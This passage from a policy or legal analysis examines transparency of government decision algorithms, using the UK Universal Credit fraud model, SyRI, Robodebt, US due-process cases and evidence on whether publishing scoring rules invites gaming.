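The British case concerned a system still in use. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An advance is an early payment for people who cannot wait for their first regular one, so a delay can leave an applicant without money for food or rent.

The Public Law Project used freedom-of-information law to obtain a redacted copy of the department's own analysis of whether the system was fair. The department carried out the analysis in February 2024, and the Guardian reported it that December. The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality, meaning that the system's selections differed between groups by more than chance would explain.

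The department withheld the details that would have shown which ages or nationalities the system selected too often, saying fraudsters could exploit them. Readers therefore knew there was a disparity, but not whom it affected or how large it was.

The DWP's phrase could describe a trivial difference or a serious one, because statistical significance depends on the number of people as well as the size of the gap. If a system selects 5% of 100,000 people in one group and 5.3% of 100,000 in another, the gap is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. If it selects 5% of 1,000 people in one group and 7% of 1,000 in another, the gap is almost seven times as large but falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

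The department said the analysis raised no immediate concerns about discrimination or unfair treatment, partly because a member of staff always made the final decision. That safeguard protects people from a wrong final decision, but it does not address complaints about who has to wait while staff investigate. The department also had not tested for differences by race, sex, religion, sexual orientation or pregnancy.

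Despite the redactions, this disclosure may have been the most useful of the five to people seeking to challenge a system in operation. It was only ten months old, it described the current system, and the department could not easily dispute it because the department had written it. It also identified missing tests that members of parliament or a court could ask the department to carry out. The Public Law Project obtained all of this without the code. But the document did not explain what had caused the disparities, and publishing it did not stop the department from using the system.

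### How often requests fail

These five cases make outsiders look more successful than they usually are, because requests that produce nothing rarely attract attention. For a more systematic study, published in 2018, the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 open-records requests to public bodies in 23 US states, asking about six prediction programs. Courts, police, child-welfare agencies and schools used these programs for purposes such as deciding whom to release before trial and rating teachers.

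In almost every case, the professors did not receive the information they needed to judge how a program worked and whether it worked well. Some agencies cited trade secrets or agreements with suppliers, but a bigger obstacle was that many agencies did not have the records. They had adopted a program without getting an explanation of how its developers built it, or had not written down what they wanted it to achieve and whether it did.

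A right of access cannot fix that, so Brauneis and Goodman recommended that governments create such records and require suppliers to provide them. They also concluded that agencies could become far more transparent without releasing code, by disclosing a program's purpose, its designers' choices and the evidence that it worked. BOSCO's specification and the DWP's fairness analysis both support this conclusion.

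The survey is old, and 42 requests about six programs are too few to give a reliable failure rate for all public algorithms. The newer evidence is mixed. Rotterdam and Amsterdam have let outsiders examine a whole model, and Spain's highest court has ordered a government to hand over code. But Civio, which won the Spanish case, has not received the code, so a count based only on court decisions would wrongly treat that case as a success. FSFE also reports that a Dutch volunteer lost a legal case for the code of Debat Direct, an app that only shows live parliamentary debates.

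Outsiders who fail to get code can sometimes learn how a system works in other ways. Spanish prisons use a table of risk factors, unchanged since 1993, when deciding on temporary leave. Civio analysed 250 court decisions about the table and built a simulator that lets people see how it works. Civio also asked how the police were using VeriPol, a program for spotting false crime reports, and found that they had stopped using it in October 2024 because it lacked legal validity. A lawsuit for VeriPol's code could have taken years, and the police might have stopped using the program before the case ended.

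The table compares what outsiders obtained in the five European cases.

| System | Main ground for withholding | What outsiders obtained, and when | What it showed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSCO, Spain | Intellectual property and security | Documents after a 2019 order; no code in Civio's public file by August 2026 | Eligible people refused | Civio worked with officials on errors; court ordered release of the code |
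| Family-benefits score, France | Risk of evasion | Old code, published 2023 | Poverty and disability benefits raised scores | Legal challenge in 2024 |
| Welfare model, Rotterdam | City at first withheld the trained model | Code, model and training data, analysed 2023 | Sex, children and language affected scores | City had already suspended it |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | None; voluntary | Model and trial results, reported 2025 | Bias changed direction in use | City had already abandoned it |
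| Universal Credit advances, UK | Risk of fraud, for the redacted details | Redacted fairness analysis, 2024 | Disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality | Department kept using it |

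## Do notices and reasons let people challenge a decision?

Someone who has lost a benefit or a job usually wants to know why it happened to them and how to get the decision changed, whereas campaigners and reporters asked for code to judge a whole system. In many countries, administrative or constitutional law requires the organisation that made the decision to tell the person at least part of this.

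### The duty to mention the algorithm

France has one of the broadest duties of this kind. Under a 2016 law, public bodies must say when they have based a decision about a named person or company on an algorithm. *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite* (2020), a government guide from data.gouv.fr, counts Excel workbooks and paper scoring grids as algorithms. The duty applies even if an official makes the final decision. The notice must name the responsible body, give the algorithm's purpose, and explain how to obtain its rules and the main features of their application.

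The notice is therefore meant to lead to a fuller disclosure. Under a decree in the Journal officiel (2017), people who ask should learn how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used, and how it weighted those data in their case. In the earlier example of the city with a points system, a claimant would learn that a change of address had counted 30 points against them and a varying income 20. If the authority does not reply within a month, the person has two months to complain to the commission on access to administrative documents.

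Since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision without the notice has been void. The penalty is strong because the person does not have to show that the algorithm made a mistake. But it does not apply if an official took part in the decision, even one who nearly always follows the software. The government proposed the penalty in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement No 10*, and argued that the notice could be a substantial safeguard under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, only for fully automated decisions.

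In 2018, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, added the condition that officials must understand an algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in intelligible form, how they applied it. Officials therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without their control.

The duty to give notice has a large gap in fraud detection. Public bodies can omit the notice to protect certain secrets, including those about preventing offences. An agency could also argue that choosing someone for a check is not yet a decision about them. The French family-benefits score might fall outside the rule for either reason.

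There is little evidence on compliance, but what exists suggests that compliance is poor. After the penalty took effect, a member of the Assemblée nationale asked the government why family-benefit claims, particularly for the *prime d'activité* (a supplement for people on low wages), still seemed to carry no notice, since adding one looked like a minor technical change. This was one politician's observation, so it doesn't show how common missing notices are.

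*Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman for citizens' rights, adds that the office had received few complaints about algorithms. People mostly contested the result of a decision rather than the process behind it, because they could not directly see that the process was automated. Missing or unread notices could explain this, though people may also care more about the result. Some complaints did point to problems that might affect many people, especially with Affelnet, the system that assigns pupils to upper secondary schools.

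Besides the notice in Article 26, the EU AI Act will give people a right to an explanation under Article 86. A person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not entitle anyone to the code or weights, and the Act does not make a decision void if the notice is missing.

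The EU has postponed the notice duty to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, but people probably won't be able to use it any sooner, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules defining those systems start on the same date. Before the postponement, the Défenseur des droits expected that the full set of rules for high-risk systems would not apply until 2030.

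### Reasons full enough to contest

Dutch courts developed a stronger duty in disputes over nitrogen pollution. Authorities granted permits to livestock farms relying on AERIUS, software that estimates how much nitrogen a farm, road or factory will deposit on nearby nature reserves. Environmental groups challenged the permits. In 2017 the judicial division of the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, held that an authority must fully and promptly disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind such a calculation, without waiting for a request.

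Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, trace this to the duties to give reasons and take due care, and to equality of arms, the principle that both sides in a case need a fair chance to argue it. If only the authority knows how the software reached its figure, the other side can do little more than say the figure looks wrong.

A second AERIUS judgment, in 2018, eased the duty. The authority must explain its choices about data specific to the case, such as the number of cattle on a farm. It need not supply the whole standard dataset, such as emission figures for each type of barn, unless someone needs the data for an appeal and asks for them, which they should do as specifically as possible. This spares officials from publishing a huge file with every permit, but a neighbour who does not know that the software uses a standard figure for barns will not think to ask for it.

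The permits failed for a different reason. In May 2019 the Council of State ruled that authorities could not base permits on the national nitrogen programme, because the programme relied on uncertain future improvements to nature. People could find this flaw in the policy without the source code. The AERIUS duty is close to the "reasoned transparency" of Coglianese and Lehr, and it works best for challenging assumptions that officials chose, such as this one.

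The Italian Council of State went further in a case about teachers. In 2015 Italy hired teachers in large numbers and used an algorithm to assign them to posts across the country. Some highly ranked teachers had to move to distant provinces, while lower-ranked candidates got the posts those teachers had wanted. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court accepted that software suited such a large and repetitive task. But it treated the algorithm as a kind of administrative rule, so teachers and judges had to be able to find out who had written it, how it reached its decisions, and what data and priorities it used.

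Nobody could explain the assignments in this way, and the court ruled for the teachers on that ground, without requiring them to find an error in the program. In judgment 8472, that December, the court also rejected suppliers' confidentiality as an excuse, reasoning that a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the openness this requires. Bonnet Parejo (2025), in *El principio de transparencia algorítmica en el Derecho público español*, sees a similar link between access to code and the duty to give reasons in the Spanish BOSCO ruling.

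Private companies have a related duty under the GDPR. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the credit company had assessed her. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the credit company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

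The word "actually" rules out a general account of how credit scoring works. The court suggested that a company could tell the person contesting a decision how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer. But it held that merely sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

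A customer who receives only an explanation has to trust that the company is being honest, a problem the court partly addressed. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the same court had held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so companies cannot avoid the duty just by leaving the final decision to someone else.

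The case also shows that enforcing such a right can take so long that few people would persist over a phone contract. An Austrian court had found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by failing to explain itself. The question reached the EU court only because another Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, did not know what the company should provide.

### Fair procedure in American courts

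The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty or property without due process, which generally includes notice and a fair chance to respond. American courts have given different answers about what a fair chance means when the formula behind a decision is secret.

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS that compares pupils' test results with a statistical model's predictions. The district used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and the district neither calculated the scores nor checked them. The teachers' expert said nobody could verify a score without the equations, code and assumptions, and the district conceded that teachers could not do so independently. When the district found a mistake in one teacher's score, it would not correct it, because each score depended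 on the others and a correction would mean recalculating them all.

In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial, but rejected their other constitutional arguments. The district settled that October, agreeing not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as teachers could not verify them. The teachers got this remedy without showing that any particular score was wrong, and without the public learning how SAS calculated the scores.

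In Idaho, disclosure came first. The state used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, and sharply cut many of them. Its letters gave the new budget but did not properly explain the reduction. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked how the formula worked, officials called it a trade secret, and a federal judge ordered them to disclose it. The formula was a spreadsheet, and according to Richard Eppink, one of the lawyers, the state had thrown out about two-thirds of the records it was meant to be based on because they were incomplete or made no sense.

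In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process. The state agreed in a settlement to restore budgets while it developed a new method. The people affected learned of the harm from their letters, but they needed the formula and the data behind it to prove what caused it.

In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. It cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. The lawsuits that followed revealed that a contractor's version of the software mishandled both cerebral palsy and diabetes. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The answers staff entered were also a problem. For example, one assessor recorded that a patient had no foot problems because the patient's foot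 had been amputated.

A state judge struck the system down in 2018 because officials had not properly told the public about the change before making it. Citron had warned of this failure ten years earlier. The coding errors helped to show the harm but were not the basis for the remedy.

Eric Loomis had less success. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison after he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had seen a COMPAS report that rated Loomis at high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the report's accuracy because the company that made the tool kept secret how it weighted each factor. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court said he could check his questionnaire answers and the criminal record the tool used. It also relied on the sentencing judge's assurance that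 the score had not decided the sentence.

The court did require future reports to warn in writing that the method was secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies, including ProPublica's, had raised questions about its treatment of minority defendants. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result, but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a serious problem. Her colleagues had refused to let the tool's maker file a brief explaining it.

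The court's reasoning on accuracy is weak because correct answers do not guarantee a correct score. In the Arkansas case, a patient with cerebral palsy could have checked every answer on the form and found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the calculation. The better argument for the different outcomes is that the formulas in Arkansas and Idaho largely determined a person's care, while a judge could depart from COMPAS. But even with a warning, a judge who does not know how a score was calculated has no good way to decide how much weight to give it.

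### The operator's duty to know

The Houston district could not answer the teachers' questions partly because it had never put them to SAS. In Britain, the Court of Appeal has held that such ignorance can itself be unlawful.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, twice went near facial-recognition cameras that South Wales Police were using in Cardiff. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the court ruled the deployments unlawful, partly because the rules left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court also found that the force had not adequately assessed the effects on data protection.

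The court's third finding concerned the duty of British public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. The force had never tried to find out whether its software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. A witness from the supplier said that the training data were balanced but that the details were commercially confidential. The judges understood why a company might keep such details confidential, but held that the force could not rely on the witness's statement to meet its own duty.

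Bridges won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but not a permanent ban. He did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. The ruling helped produce the missing evidence. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police had the software tested by the National Physical Laboratory, which published the results in 2023. At the recommended setting, it found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race or sex. At lower settings, wrong matches were more common for Black people. South Wales Police went on using the technology, although Bridges had wanted it stopped.

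### SyRI and the secret model

In the Dutch SyRI case, the government refused to explain its model even to the judges. SyRI was a legal and technical framework for linking government files to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Agencies asked the social affairs minister to run a project, usually covering one neighbourhood. A body called the Information Bureau replaced names with codes, linked the agencies' files, and compared them with a risk model.

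The state gave the court only an outline of the model. Each risk indicator added points, with more points for less probable circumstances, and cases that scored below a cut-off were dropped. One published example was a couple who claimed benefits at two addresses while living at one. The Bureau restored the names in the remaining cases and passed them to the ministry's inspectorate, whose analysts decided whom to report to the agencies. A risk report could stay on file for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it.

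The law allowed the use of 17 categories of data. The Hague District Court (2020) found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that the list left out. The only announcement the state had to make was a notice in the Government Gazette at the start of each project. It did not have to tell people that it had used their data, or even filed a risk report about them, though they could ask to see the register of reports. To find out about a report, a resident would have had to read the Gazette, recognise their neighbourhood and think of asking to see the register.

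Other checks had already failed. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the data protection authority and the Council of State both criticised the plans because they barely limited what data officials could collect. The government largely ignored this criticism, and parliament adopted the legislation without a debate. The government later refused to give members of parliament the details too, fearing the information would become public and help fraudsters.

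In March 2018 a coalition of civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued, and the largest trade union federation later joined them. They went to a civil court because, as Verboeket and van den Brink explain, Dutch administrative courts review individual decisions and cannot rule directly on an act of parliament or on the use of a system as such. Suing in a civil court also meant they didn't need a claimant who was the subject of a risk report. Such a person would have been hard to find, because nobody had to tell people about these reports.

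The coalition described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning, a form of machine learning. The state said that it only compared existing files using a simple decision tree. The Hague District Court wrote that it was "unable to assess the correctness of the position of the State". The state had withheld the model, its indicators and any other information that would have let the judges check, saying that citizens could adjust their behaviour in response.

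The judges accepted, as a working assumption, that the state was not using deep learning at the time. They agreed that fighting fraud was a pressing need, and did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. They asked instead whether the legislation struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The secrecy then counted against the state. Officials had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, so it might have linked fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. Nobody outside the government could check whether the model's designers had dealt with this danger. The state pointed out that analysts reviewed each case for false alarms, but how they made the final selection was also secret. People named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and people whose data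 had produced no report could not tell whether officials had been entitled to use that data. The court also objected that no independent body reviewed a project before it began.

On 5 February 2020 it ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, because the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model, "or at least" the lack of further legal safeguards to make up for this. They did not say that a model must always be public, so a government could argue that a secret model is lawful if an independent inspector examines it properly.

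The coalition had also asked for the models, but the court refused. It said that a separate administrative procedure was available for requesting them, and that the state did not have to disclose a model just because the legislation was unlawful. Outsiders thus stopped SyRI without seeing how it worked, and the public never learned whether it had been biased. SyRI may also have been of little use. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) cites a 2019 de Volkskrant report that agencies had completed only two of the five projects they had requested and had found no new fraud.

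Publicity had some effect before the ruling. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says public debate grew after the groups announced the lawsuit. Residents of two Rotterdam neighbourhoods protested in early 2019, and the mayor soon halted the project there because of doubts about its legal basis.

The victory was limited, because the court struck down only the provisions specific to SyRI and left in place a neighbouring section that lets agencies share data to fight fraud. Reporters later asked Utrecht under freedom-of-information law whether it used algorithms to predict welfare fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* recounts that the city and several national agencies had been profiling residents of Overvecht, a low-income neighbourhood, in much the same way as SyRI. Working with Argos, a programme from the broadcaster VPRO, the reporters found that agencies had singled out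 dozens of poor neighbourhoods. The risk indicators included having a baby as a single mother on welfare, and some projects had drawn on the algorithm from the childcare benefits scandal.

The minister ordered an external review, which found that the agencies had taken too few measures against discrimination and could not monitor whether their criteria picked out some groups too often. Parliament received the results in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024), almost five years after the judgment. By then no neighbourhood projects were running, and the agencies promised not to start any until they had followed up the recommendations. Wieringa's *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, a study of everyone who tried to hold SyRI to account, concludes mainly that once politicians fail to question a system at the start, others find it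 very hard to correct later. The protests in Rotterdam and the lawsuit show that correction is possible, but the lawsuit took almost two years and did not end the practice.

### Robodebt

Unlike SyRI's targets, who did not know about the system, Australians caught up in the Robodebt scheme received letters, and the rule that harmed them was easy to explain. From 2015 the government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not prove what they had earned each fortnight, officials divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

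Australia calculates these benefits by the fortnight, so the assumption was wrong for anyone whose income varied. Suppose someone is unemployed for half the year and then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half, or A$26,000 in all. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
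|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Apparent debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

This person reported everything correctly but would still appear to owe A$5,850. To disprove the debt, they might have to find payslips from several years earlier, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed.

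Outsiders quickly discovered and understood the error. By early 2017, newspapers were explaining the averaging, and a campaign called #NotMyDebt was collecting people's stories. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that the letters were unclear. Officials improved them, but the new letters still demanded money that people might not owe.

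The government also had legal warnings. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised internally that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal to a higher body, whose ruling would have been public. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not cite them. A successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt, and the scheme continued.

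Court cases nearly ended the same way. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, officials recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court nothing to decide. Officials dropped Deanna Amato's debt too, but the government had already taken her tax refund to pay it, so her lawyers could continue her case. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had no proper basis for her debt, and it stopped relying on averages alone. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

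Robodebt is the clearest evidence against relying on notices. The notices let people detect the harm, and knowing the averaging rule was enough to prove it, yet the scheme lasted for more than two years after critics explained what was wrong. Publishing the source code would have added little, but it would have helped much more to publish the tribunal's decisions, because anyone who received a letter could then have quoted a ruling that the method was unlawful.

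A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. It recommended that future automated decisions be accompanied by plain-language explanations on departments' websites, publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. Such a body could have asked in 2015 for the legal advice, which the people receiving the letters did not know existed.

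## Are the reasons given for secrecy sound?

The Australian royal commission's proposal to publish the rules behind automated decisions would meet objections in most governments. Agencies and suppliers say that people would game published rules, attackers would exploit published code, companies would lose trade secrets, and released training data would expose the people in it. There is also some evidence that seeing how a model works can mislead people. Some of these objections are much stronger than others, and most also apply to disclosing how AI is used.

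### When people can game a rule

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that agencies and companies use the threat of gaming far too broadly to justify secrecy. A scoring system relies on proxies, things it can measure that stand in for things it can't. Publishing the rule leads to harmful gaming only if people can easily change a proxy without changing what it stands for.

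Suppose the city that scores benefit claims uses two inputs: the claimant's age, taken from birth records, and their answer to the question "Have your working hours changed in the past three months?" The city then announces that being under 25 or answering yes raises the score. Without the announcement, 200 of every 1,000 people would have answered yes. Of those 200, 150 now answer no, including 70 of the 80 whose claims contain errors.

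| | Claims with errors, rule secret | Claims with errors, rule published |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 50 of 250 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| 25 or over | 70 of 750 (9%) | 70 of 750 (9%) |
| Answered yes | 80 of 200 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Answered no | 40 of 800 (5%) | 110 of 950 (12%) |

Claims that had a yes to the question about hours used to be eight times as likely to contain an error as those with a no, but are now less than twice as likely. Age still predicts errors as well as it did before, because claimants can't change it. Secrecy would only partly protect the question, since anyone who reads it on the form can guess that the answer matters. The city could instead get the hours from employers' payroll records, which claimants can't easily falsify.

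Some responses to a published rule are good for everyone. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a borrower who learns that paying debts on time improves a credit score, starts doing so, and becomes a safer borrower. They also point out that knowing what a system predicts usually doesn't help people game it. A prisoner who learns that a parole tool predicts rearrest can't use this to lower the score, but can object that the parole board cares about violent crime. Cofone and Strandburg therefore think operators should generally disclose what their systems predict.

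A model that combines many inputs is harder to game because people may have to change several at once. But a trick that works once on a model will work every time until someone changes the model, whereas an interviewer might become suspicious.

Two of the refusals in the European welfare cases look weak by Cofone and Strandburg's test. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions would not say which ages and nationalities its fraud model selected too often, although an ordinary applicant cannot change either. Its best defence would be that organised fraudsters with stolen identities can choose whom to impersonate. The French family-benefits agency also kept its current code secret because it feared evasion, but few people would give up a disability allowance to lower their score.

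However, people do game decision systems. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research from Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that decided who was eligible for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In another study the paper cites, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey.

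### What revealing the rule cost in Kenya

The economists Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured what is lost through transparency in a field experiment, described in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those of Kenyan lenders, which use such data to decide who gets a loan. Secrecy does not always protect these lenders. In one case the researchers cite, a fraudster with 30 SIM cards spent months working out a lender's secret rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

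The app gave each participant a weekly challenge. Early challenges either required nothing or rewarded one behaviour, such as receiving calls, so that the researchers could measure how easily people changed it. Later ones offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. The researchers chose at random who saw only the goal and who also saw the formula, with a calculator for trying out numbers of calls and texts. They also chose at random whether the formula was a standard statistical model or one that allowed for people trying to manipulate it.

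The second version assumes that a change in behaviour costs more the larger it is. Suppose a rule pays *w* for each extra call or text, and changing the number by *d* costs a person ½*cd*², where *c* measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The person's net gain is *wd* − ½*cd*², which is highest when

*d* = *w* / *c*

The standard formula for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. Dividing these amounts by the researchers' estimates of *c*, 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls, implies that a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only about one more call. The manipulation-aware formula cut the deduction to 0.107 cents per text, which would reduce the change to about three texts. It shifted some weight to evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

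Across all the challenges, the standard formula's payments were typically wrong by $3.78 when the formula was secret and by $4.64 when participants could see it, an increase of 23%. When participants could see the manipulation-aware formula, its payments were typically wrong by $4.13, 9.3% more than the secret standard formula's. These estimates are uncertain. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, a 2023 draft by the same researchers, reported increases of 17% and 6% instead.

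An agency that published its own fraud model might not see the same 23% or 9% loss. The Kenyan formulas used at most three behaviours, so people could understand and game them more easily than a model with hundreds of inputs. On the other hand, the prizes were small, and the participants were not professional fraudsters. The formulas for income and intelligence were also poor to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in either.

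The experiment shows that the accuracy lost to transparency depends partly on how the formula is designed, and that an operator can estimate the loss in advance. The researchers' model, using only the early challenges, predicted that revealing the manipulation-aware formula would reduce accuracy by 9.8%, close to the actual figure. An agency that refuses to publish a rule for fear of gaming could at least say which inputs people could change and how much accuracy it expects to lose.

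### Attackers and trade secrets

The security objection is weak when it applies equally to all software, which is partly why Spain's Supreme Court rejected it in the BOSCO case. In its guidance, the UK government tells departments that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence", and that if a register entry would put a system at risk, the system probably has flaws that need fixing anyway. Specific risks are more convincing, but often easy to avoid. For example, naming an official in an entry could help a scammer target that person, so the government suggests giving a team's email address instead.

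Suppliers have better grounds to fear losing a trade secret. As Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) explains, a patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for 20 years, while a trade secret lasts only as long as its owner can keep it. Software companies often rely on secrecy because patents are expensive and not always available for their technology. If a government publishes a supplier's code, the supplier can permanently lose trade secret protection. But the law has never protected a trade secret from a rival who discovers the same method independently or takes the product apart to see how it works.

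A supplier's loss also depends on what the government discloses. A competitor would learn very little about how to build the product from error rates for each group of claimants. A government can agree with the supplier on any other disclosures before it buys, as Amsterdam does in its contracts, and pay more if the supplier wants compensation.

Commercial interests can also motivate the objection that disclosure lets people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg point out that an operator worried about gaming can either invest in better proxies or keep its weak ones secret. Secrecy will often be cheaper for the operator, while the people it scores wrongly suffer much of the harm.

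### People in the training data

The privacy objection is the hardest to answer. Removing the names from Rotterdam's 12,707 training records would not have made them safe to publish. Suppose the records distinguished 50 ages, two sexes, 20 neighbourhoods and four family sizes. That makes 8,000 combinations, with fewer than two records for each on average. A neighbour who knew those four facts about someone could often find the right row and read everything else in it.

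Privacy is a good reason not to publish training data about individuals, but not a reason to withhold written rules. It is also a reason not to publish deployment logs, which are the most informative kind of usage disclosure but are as sensitive as the training data. An agency can reduce the privacy risk by publishing totals for large groups, which would be enough to reveal a disparity like the one between the city's groups A and B.

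### Readers who trust the model too much

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people use it well. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about each flat, others saw only its predictions, and a separate group had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same predicted price for nearly every flat, including all the ordinary ones, so differences in their answers came from how the researchers had presented the model.

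People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people given an eight-fact model with its formula hidden, even though most people would have done better to accept the model's price.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who had seen a formula corrected this mistake less than people who had not. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, and got the same result.

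The other two experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the flat itself. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out the unusual flats, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

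These findings matter most for officials who review a model's decisions one at a time. A caseworker who sees the formula behind every flag may miss more mistakes, which would weaken the human review that agencies often cite as a safeguard. Caseworkers could catch more mistakes if they recorded their own view first, or if the software highlighted unusual cases.

The findings are a weak reason to keep models from expert auditors. The participants were members of the public estimating the prices of a series of flats, while an auditor can spend weeks looking for faults in the formula itself. An auditor who saw that each bathroom added $350,000 could test the model on a small flat with three bathrooms. But the experiments did not include experts, who might also overlook things when given too much detail. An auditor could reduce this risk by studying the system's results before examining how the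 model works.

### The same objections to registers

Governments use many of the same reasons to withhold information about where and how they use AI. The UK government's guidance on its recording standard acknowledges that publication could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, endanger health and safety, or help people game a process. The guidance bases its exemptions on those in freedom-of-information law. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (December 2024) sets out which tools the compulsory scheme covers and how departments should handle sensitive information.

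On paper, the exemptions are fairly narrow. The guidance says that an entry with some fields redacted and a brief explanation is better than no entry. It says complete secrecy will be unusual, and gives the example of a tool whose very existence is sensitive. For a fraud detector, it suggests limiting detail about the design and data, but says it may still be safe to describe how the tool fits into the overall decision. This is sensible, because someone who knows only that a fraud detector exists doesn't know which inputs to change to evade it.

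In policing, though, information about how AI is used can be easier to exploit than information about how it works. A wanted person who knows where the police will put a facial-recognition camera can take another street, but would gain little from the model's weights. This could justify keeping future camera locations secret, but not hiding how many alerts a camera produced last year and how many were wrong. Nor does it justify withholding whole database entries from the public, as the EU will for policing systems.

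Exemptions also make a register's gaps harder to interpret. If a British tool has no entry, it may be exempt, the department may have overlooked it, or the entry may not be finished. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, another page of government guidance, lets departments either publish an entry or show how they plan to. Each department could reduce the doubt by publishing how many tools it has exempted and on what grounds, without naming them. A body with access to the full list would need to check the count.

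### Partial remedies

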